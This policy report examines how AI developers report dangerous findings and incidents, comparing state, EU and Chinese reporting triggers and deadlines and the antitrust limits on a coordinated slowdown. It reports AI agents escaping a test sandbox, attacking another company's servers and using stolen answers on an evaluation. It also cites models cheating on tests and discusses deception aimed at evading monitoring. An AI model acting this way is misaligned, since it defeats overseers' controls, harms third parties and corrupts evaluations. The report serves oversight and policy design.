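# How AI developers warn governments and rivals of dangerous findings, and the antitrust limits on a joint pause

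## Who warns whom, and about what

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test new models before release, partly to look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a test finds one, or when a safeguard fails, people outside the company may need to know within days or even hours. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require developers to report certain events, and developers have also made voluntary promises. Antitrust law limits what rival companies may agree to do in response to a warning.

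Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended corporate networks with no human help. Nobody has used it in an attack and no customer has access to it, but the company's engineers already use it to write code. The network operators, the government and a competitor whose next model may reach the same ability a few months later do not know about the finding, and whether they learn of it depends largely on the company. If they knew, the operators could repair weak points, the government could run its own tests and prepare for attacks, and the competitor could check its own model and guard it more closely.

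### Why the knowledge stays inside

The critical capability period is the stretch of months when a developer's models gain abilities that could cause large-scale harm or automate AI research, but adequate safeguards do not yet exist. Outsiders know least during this period because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model. Outside researchers could not have bought access to that model to find out beforehand how it would behave. One incident is little evidence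 of how often companies run such models in risky settings, but it shows that a model can do damage outside the company before the public can examine it.

Public records do not fill the gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal with co-authors at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. The database did not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses, so the model in the example above would not appear there.

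Automated AI research makes the problem worse. According to Holland & Knight, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers' use of AI to build better AI has begun to shorten the time between generations of models. If he is right, a company may gain more by using a strong model internally than by selling it quickly, and a duty to warn that begins at release would begin too late.

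### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people in the field often treat as one.

| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | Back and forth among companies, researchers and governments |
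| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After a qualifying event, within a set period | One way, typically from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containing the harm and repairing the damage | Real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case |

The activities also differ in how binding they are. Sharing is voluntary and depends on trust. Reporting is usually required by a law, regulation or order, and is triggered by an event that meets a written definition. Response is operational work that the affected developer mostly leads, with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists and sometimes government agencies.

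The testers' discovery fits poorly in the reporting row because they have found an ability but nothing has happened yet. Whether a statute covers such a finding depends on how it defines the trigger for reporting. If no statute covers it, the discovery falls under information sharing. The Forum gives a nearly identical example, in which a developer chooses to brief an agency on a novel capability or on early results from red-teaming (tests in which staff play the attacker). The exchange may be informal, and the two sides decide what is useful to share. Companies are therefore freest to withhold the earliest warnings, which leave the most time to prepare.

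US federal guidance from October 2026 has the same gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The Hugging Face attack fits the first definition. A model that can break into networks, but has done so only where its testers told it to, fits neither, because its actions were instructed. The agencies also count an attacker's instructions, so they do not treat an agent that obeys a hidden malicious prompt as the primary cause of a control incident.

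People disagree about how much reporting in this grey area should be mandatory. The Forum wants companies to share near misses and other early signals voluntarily. Its staff argue that broad reporting requirements would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. Kolt and colleagues say developers should report near misses, along with evidence of dangerous capabilities, to governments, one another and independent experts. The Forum's preference calls for some caution because its members are the companies that would have to file the reports. But its concern about volume is reasonable, since an agency with a small staff can read only so much. The main question is whether companies will share bad news when they don't have to.

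### The receivers and what each can do

Companies warn governments and one another, and governments warn companies and other governments. Warnings from companies to governments have the most recipients. Kolt and colleagues propose that a government body receiving sensitive findings should have enough security to keep them secret, the technical competence to understand them, the resources and legal authority to act on them, and independence. It is hard to name a body that has all four.

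In the United States, the obvious agency for a developer to warn first is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center can test a model and tell the rest of the government what it found, but it cannot compel a developer to hand one over. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

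CAISI is also weak in ways that matter to a company deciding whether to confide in it. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier report, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the center prominence and perhaps money. A direct line to the White House could speed up an urgent warning, but it reduces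 the center's independence, which is on Kolt's list.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October guidance puts legally required reports first, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and to law enforcement. Developers should then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses, explaining not just that agents compromised a system but also what they did without permission and why. The agencies also want developers to notify the owners of any systems that agents broke into, including those used only to reach another target.

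The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money than CAISI and a similar legal position. It tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model or block its release. By 2024, some developers had promised the British government early or priority access to their models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of the group. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers apply to models that companies place on that market. They are harder to apply to a model that a company uses only in its own American offices, which is the more likely situation in the critical capability period.

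State agencies in the US receive the formal reports. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, collects notices of "critical safety incidents", the term that California, New York and Illinois all use for events that trigger a report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that fails to send one. A state office can keep a record, alert other officials and penalize developers that don't report, but it is poorly placed to check their technical claims itself.

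The main route for warnings between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share certain safety information. Six firms took part in the first phase: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum can send a warning to all of them at once under confidentiality terms, but it has no authority over what they do next. It also said in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any Chinese developer.

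SpaceXAI does belong to a newer group. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary White House accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The meetings give rivals a chance to talk, but agreeing to discuss standards is not a promise to warn one another.

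A rival that receives a warning can look for the same ability in its own models, revise its emergency plans or delay a release. Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute their own, to prevent free-riding. Rivals would learn about risks and safeguards, but only governments would receive details of training and deployment. Kolt and colleagues concede that this line is hard to draw. A new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions, for example, is a safety measure that also makes the model a better product.

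The least information flows from governments back to companies. A company that warns CAISI would like to know whether others have seen the same thing, but the center's public reports have stopped. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released even the testing framework it finalised in August. However, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans a standing community in which organisations exchange lessons from incidents, and it will study what AI-specific information sharing and reporting require. Between governments, the American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly. A government could in principle also relay one developer's warning to the others, so that rivals would not have to deal with each other directly.

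### Why antitrust law enters

That last possibility matters because rivals who hear the same warning may stop the same work at the same time. A company that halts alone has made a business decision, but if several competitors agree to halt, customers get fewer or later products than competition would have given them. Such an arrangement can look like an agreement to limit output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, exists partly to prevent. Holland & Knight warn that regulators or courts could characterise a joint slowdown this way even when safety is the motive. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the federal antitrust laws, and private parties can also sue. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI. They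 based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and the reply of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. OpenAI sees talking as different from stopping. Chris Lehane, its top lobbyist, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

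## Which findings must be reported

A trigger is an event or discovery that creates a duty to report. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four main kinds of trigger, which differ in how early the warning comes and how easily a company can tell that it must report.

The simplest trigger for a report is harm, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital's computers. Harm of this kind is easy to recognize, but the report comes too late to prevent it. A capability threshold gives earlier notice. The developer reports when a model can do a named dangerous thing, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided, whether or not anyone has used it that way. This works only if the developer runs the right test and the threshold is set correctly. A safeguard failure can also be a trigger. An agent getting out of a closed test environment may injure no one and still be good evidence that a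 worse escape is possible. The broadest trigger is any unexpected result that changes the estimate of risk. Its breadth lets it cover dangers that no legislator thought of, but also makes it hard to define in terms a company's lawyers can apply.

The reporting duties in US state law depend mostly on harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of them because it involved a failed safeguard, a demonstrated capability and a surprise, but fairly little harm.

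### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, defines four categories:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
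- Harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialized.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The wording is the same in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted version as closely tracking the other two states' definitions.

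Two of the categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which all three states define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

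The deception category is therefore the only one that does not require actual harm. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online analysis, late amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. If so, the earlier draft would have put OpenAI in a much harder position after the Hugging Face attack, because the remaining question would have been whether agents that escape their test environment are out of control.

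All three states set a shorter deadline for a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The event must still fit one of the four categories, so imminent risk is not a fifth trigger. If a developer fears imminent deaths from a theft of weights but nobody has yet been hurt, it does not clearly owe a report under this provision.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. New York and Illinois have similar rules. A worrying test result that is not an incident could reach officials by this slower route, but the company writes the summary and largely decides what to assess.

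### The Hugging Face attack and the deception category

Shortly after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report it. They discuss all three state laws together, but only California's could have required a report in July. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of New York's reporting duties, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the same date for Illinois. Since the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, it would have been reportable in California only under the deception category, and only if it met every part of that definition.

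One condition for a mandatory report is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done so, because they bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's evaluation with stolen information. But they also say the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Such an attempt would make the case for a mandatory report much stronger.

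The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena do not treat this requirement separately, but it matters here. OpenAI had confined the agents to an environment without internet access, and they plainly defeated that control, but they did so by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which is not the same as deceiving the developer. Using stolen answers looks more like deception, but it subverts the developer's monitoring only if a test of hacking ability counts as monitoring, and a lawyer could argue either side of that.

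The behavior must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were being evaluated, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, but the test was meant to measure whether agents could exploit software in a controlled setting. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met, since they knew of nothing suggesting that OpenAI had designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. The wording supports their reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit.

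Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. They argue that most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or destruction described in the statute.

This is the least convincing step in their argument. The deception category requires a demonstration of risk, and the modest damage at Hugging Face does not settle how much risk the attack revealed. The statutory definition also covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from a developer's control, and the July attack involved both. Agents that find an unknown flaw, leave their test environment and break into another company without being told to are at least some evidence of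 what could happen with a more important target. OpenAI could still argue that the definition is not met. The definition does not specify what "increased" is measured against, which could be the previous model or what the company already believed. It also requires a material risk of harm on a very large scale, which one break-in may not prove.

So a report was arguably not required, though mainly because of the word "deceptive". The October 2026 federal guidance avoids that difficulty because an event can be a "control incident" without a finding that the agents deceived anyone. But the guidance is voluntary and came three months after the attack.

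The report must also explain why the incident qualifies, so a developer that is unsure whether its model was deceptive has to take a position on the hardest question before it can complete the form. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not demand it in advance. New York and Illinois reduce the problem somewhat because their duty begins once a developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. A company with strong but incomplete evidence would find it harder to stay silent in New York.

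### Broader triggers

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organization METR, lists what the code's signatories must report. The list covers deaths, serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code.

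The Hugging Face attack fits the European list more easily than the Californian one, because an intrusion into another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the European duty, like the Commission's other powers, may not reach a model used only internally. The Europeans also ask for more detail, including a root-cause analysis and the chain of events. But their list covers only events and their consequences, not dangerous test results.

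Instead of focusing on harm, Arnold and Llerena would ask which facts would most change what the government or the public understands about the risk. They suggest unexpected findings, signs of advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without proof of deception.

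The proposal would give regulators the power to adjust the categories of reportable findings, because a behavior that surprises everyone in 2026 may be routine two years later, when reports of it would be worth little. The New York State Legislature created a limited version of this power when it authorized the responsible office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The proposal's weakness is that a company would have to guess what officials already know. Whether a finding is "unexpected" also depends on who was doing the expecting, and a developer can always claim that it saw the finding coming. Without detailed rules, this test would be hard to enforce.

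Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, tries to solve that problem by having the developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. The case is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any later event that weakens a claim would be a reportable incident. Suppose the case claims that the model cannot meaningfully help a person with no hacking expertise attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then discovers that someone is using the model for coaching on an attack against an electrical substation, that claim is in doubt, and the developer must report the discovery even if the attack fails.

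The idea comes from industries that require reports of near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator in Connecticut had to notify the regulator because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. US biosafety rules require reports when a modified organism escapes containment, even if nobody was close to falling ill. Ortega contrasts this approach with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An on-call engineer may not know whether an attack on a water plant's website meets that test, but can check a written claim.

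Ortega concedes that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since they might later have to report evidence against each one. The government could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but claims that broad would bring back much of the vagueness that made the OECD definition hard to use. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. He confines the proposal to publicly deployed systems, though he notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too, which they would need to do to cover the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had written down a claim that its test environment would contain the agents, their escape would have contradicted it, and nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents had been deceptive.

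A third proposal would produce the earliest warnings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the process that security researchers use to report software flaws privately so that defenders can fix them before attackers find out. Evidence of a dual-use ability, meaning one that can serve both attack and defense, would trigger a report. The paper borrows its definition of such abilities from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The definition covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as substantially helping non-experts to obtain chemical or biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

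A company or outside tester that finds a dangerous ability in a model would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the government, who would pass important reports to the agencies able to respond. In one hypothetical example, which assumes that everyone acts competently, a developer partway through training a model discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, which verifies the result and takes it to the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model, and federal agencies work with the company to find and repair weaknesses in the infrastructure. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve very little. A warning before any harm can be so valuable because defenders can use the same model to fix the flaws it would otherwise exploit.

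### Three cases

Three situations show how the definitions differ. In the first, a test reveals a dangerous ability but nobody is harmed. In the second, logs show an agent deleting the record of some of its actions, which might be concealment or routine cleanup. In the third, thieves copy a model's weights but nobody has been harmed yet.

| Trigger | Dangerous ability in a test | Ambiguous signs of deception | Stolen weights, no injury |
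| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws' "critical safety incident" | No, though a later summary of internal-use risks may mention it | Only if every part of the deception category fits | No |
| EU "serious incident" | No | No, unless a listed harm or breach follows | Yes |
| Arnold and Llerena's test of new information | Yes, if the field is high-risk or the result is unexpected | Probably, if the behavior is new | Yes |
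| Ortega's weakened claim | Not before public release; afterward, if the case denied the ability | After release, if the case makes a claim about control | After release, if the case relies on safeguards that thieves could remove |
| O’Brien and colleagues' dual-use capability | Yes | Unclear, since weak signs may not show a strong ability | Not in itself |

All three state laws treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to an injury. Yet even before anyone is hurt, the thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and may be able to train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Other cybersecurity laws may still require notice, but an agency that receives a general report of a network intrusion may not learn that the intruders took a frontier model.

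In the case of the ambiguous logs, the developer has most of the evidence and also the most to lose from an unfavorable reading, a problem that better drafting can't entirely remove. Arnold and Llerena's test handles this case best because it depends only on whether the behavior gives officials new information. It is also the only approach in the table likely to cover all three situations before a model's release, but it gives companies the least precise instructions.

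### Too many reports, or too few tests

If the rules are vague about which findings must be reported, some companies may report everything because they fear being punished for silence, while others may hold back because they fear that a particular report will fall outside the law's protections. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers cite the CyberTipline, which handles reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States and has struggled to manage them, as an example of the danger of over-reporting.

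The comparison is limited because a tip line for the whole internet receives reports about an enormous number of users, while few companies train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the three state laws. The reports these laws require are also short. Each gives the date, a plain description of the event, the reason it qualifies and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use. An office with a modest technical staff could handle even a few hundred more each year.

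Deception is the exception because it may be common. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt required its own notice, a company running thousands of agents could have to send several a day, and an agency could easily miss the important one. A reporting rule therefore needs a threshold for seriousness, but the one in the state laws is too high if it also excludes a model breaking into another company's systems without being told to.

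Arnold and Llerena recommend a sensible compromise, with broad categories for brief notices, narrower ones for demanding disclosures, and periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response. Companies could report familiar kinds of cheating in aggregate and send a separate notice only when something new happens. When it's unclear whether a finding must be reported, the rules should lean toward reporting, because an unnecessary one-page notice takes little work and a missed warning about stolen weights could lead to serious harm.

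A broader trigger can discourage testing if companies can avoid reporting by not looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. The state laws' deception category addresses this by exempting results from evaluations designed to elicit deception, so developers can investigate deception without creating a duty to report. But officials may never hear the results of the tests best suited to finding it.

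The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a company has made, so a company could avoid reporting a danger by not testing for it. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use. Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty for a breach at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can comply while promising only weak tests. Illinois adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028 under the May text. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test, but could not require it to adopt a better one.

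## Deadlines in law and delays in practice

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is, because much of the time between an incident and a warning may pass before anyone at the company understands what happened. Public argument about the American laws has mostly concerned length, because New York's 72-hour deadline sounds far stricter than California's 15-day one.

### When the clock starts

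A law can start the clock when the incident happens, when the developer has good reason to believe that it happened, or when the developer has established that it did. Suppose that on March 1 an agent deceives its developer and disables part of the monitoring system, in a way that a state law covers. On March 10 an engineer finds strong but incomplete evidence in the logs. On March 31 investigators confirm the cause. The last lawful day for a report would be:

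| Clock starts with | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event (March 1) | March 4 | March 16 |
| Reasonable belief (March 10) | March 13 | March 25 |
| Confirmation (March 31) | April 3 | April 15 |

Suppose investigators confirm a danger 21 days after an engineer's evidence first gives the developer reason to believe in it. A 15-day limit that starts with the engineer's evidence ends on day 15, while a 72-hour limit that starts with the investigators' conclusion ends on day 24. Starting the limit from belief instead of confirmation brings the report forward by 21 days, while cutting the limit from 15 days to 72 hours brings it forward by only 12.

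None of the laws discussed here starts its reporting deadline when the incident happens. If one did, an honest company could break the law before it knew about the incident. Such a deadline would give companies a reason to look hard for incidents, but a company that discovered an old one would already be in breach and would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but does not define "discovering". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets the law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Under that interpretation, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. A lawyer could argue that discovery comes earlier, when the evidence is strong, but the company makes the first decision about the date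 and gains nothing by choosing the earlier one.

New York nearly adopted the same rule as California. According to Route Fifty, Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline for reporting definite incidents, but legislative leaders won a 72-hour deadline and a wider trigger for reporting before she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, listed both among the protections that go beyond California's. Both remained in the law after a rewrite that became final on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

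The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The sensible reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first. A determination normally comes after a reasonable belief, so if developers could choose between the two dates, they would choose the determination and the belief clause would have no effect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, avoids this problem by counting only from the facts that support a reasonable belief.

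"Learning facts" is also a more objective test than it sounds. If the engineer in the example had the evidence on March 10, the company could not easily defend itself by pointing out that no manager drew the obvious conclusion until the end of the month.

Enforcing a reporting deadline requires proof of what the company knew and when, and the best witnesses are its own staff. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against employees with safety responsibilities who tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law, which would include reporting late. New York's act has no such provision, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. This leaves New York less well equipped than California to find out when a developer's deadline began to run, even though New York's deadline is stricter.

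The EU's code of practice takes a fourth approach and starts the clock when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This suits cases where the victim notices an attack first and nobody knows which model carried it out. It also means that a developer's clock may not start until weeks after the incident becomes public.

### The rules side by side

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The Act sets no number of days but requires providers to report without undue delay. Kodama and Chen list the periods that the code adds.

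| Law | Receiver | Clock | Required content | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
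| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Timeline; harm and affected parties; chain of events; the model's part; corrective action; root cause | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

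European rules give a company ten days to report a death but only two to report a power cut. This makes sense if the purpose of fast reporting is to let officials act, because they may be able to stop a disruption from spreading but can't help someone who has already died.

The American states set their shortest deadline for imminent danger. Once a developer "discovers" that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three states use that verb, even though reasonable belief is enough to start the ordinary deadline in New York and Illinois. The most urgent duty should not be harder to trigger than the ordinary one, but a New York developer that strongly suspects an ongoing danger to life, without having established it, could argue that it still has 72 hours.

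All three states require every company that trains a model above the computing threshold to report, but they fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to do so. A new company with billions in investment and few sales would face no fine for withholding a report. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, California's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with 3 percent in Europe. The state fines do not increase with each day of delay, although courts must consider how serious the violation was.

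None of the three states requires the developer to tell the victim, and officials have limited instructions about whom to tell. California and Illinois allow them to pass incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and state agencies. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover a foreign government. It may also pass on companies' summaries of the risks of using their own models internally, which the other two states' transfer clauses do not mention. Arnold and Llerena object that such summaries, which may hold the most important information about unreleased models, are much less useful if they stay in a state agency.

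The public waits longest to learn about incidents. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymized summaries, in annual reports that start in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. An incident in Illinois in early 2027 could take almost two years to appear in a published total.

Developers may eventually be able to meet the state deadlines by reporting to the federal government instead. Each state can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A company that chooses this option breaks state law if it fails to follow the federal document, so voluntary guidance would become binding on it. Illinois also requires the federal document to mandate independent audits, which will rule out most guidance.

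In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face ended 20 days before enforcement began. Companies already had a template for serious incident reports, which the Commission had published in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

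### The federal bills and China

No federal statute sets a deadline for reporting AI safety incidents, but a bill pending in Congress would. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a discussion draft that its sponsors circulated in mid-2026, would have allowed 15 days. On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It has four cosponsors from both parties and shortens the period to 72 hours.

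The FRONTIER Act uses the states' term "critical safety incident" but defines it more broadly. Companies would have to report unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. An agent's escape from its test environment would probably count as loss of control, though a company could dispute that because the bill does not define the term. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have no power to subpoena documents. The bill requires as little detail in these reports as the state laws do, but the department could require more by regulation.

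The bill connects reporting to action better than the state laws do. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and then for 90, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The outside organizations that assess the largest developers, perhaps five companies, would have 72 hours to refer such a risk to the department. But the bill's incident reporting rules and deadlines would replace those in California, New York and Illinois.

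China's rules focus more on unlawful content and network security than on dangerous capabilities. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content or illegal use of its service to deal with it and report it to the authorities, but set no fixed deadline. They do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. This is far shorter than any American or European deadline for AI, but the duty falls on the operator of the affected network, so in a case like the July attack the victim would have to report, not the AI developer.

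### What happened in 2026

Three incidents show how much of the delay came before the company knew of the problem and how much came after. Some dates in two of them are known only to the nearest month, so their delays are ranges.

| Incident | Event | Company learns of it | Disclosure | Event to learning | Learning to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21, to the public | 7–9 days | 1 day |
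| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September 10, to the Australian government | 32–91 days | 10–40 days |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | — | July 30, to the public | 91–120 days in all for the earliest | — |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on July 16 that it had suffered a significant breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The company moved to contain them and went public the next day.

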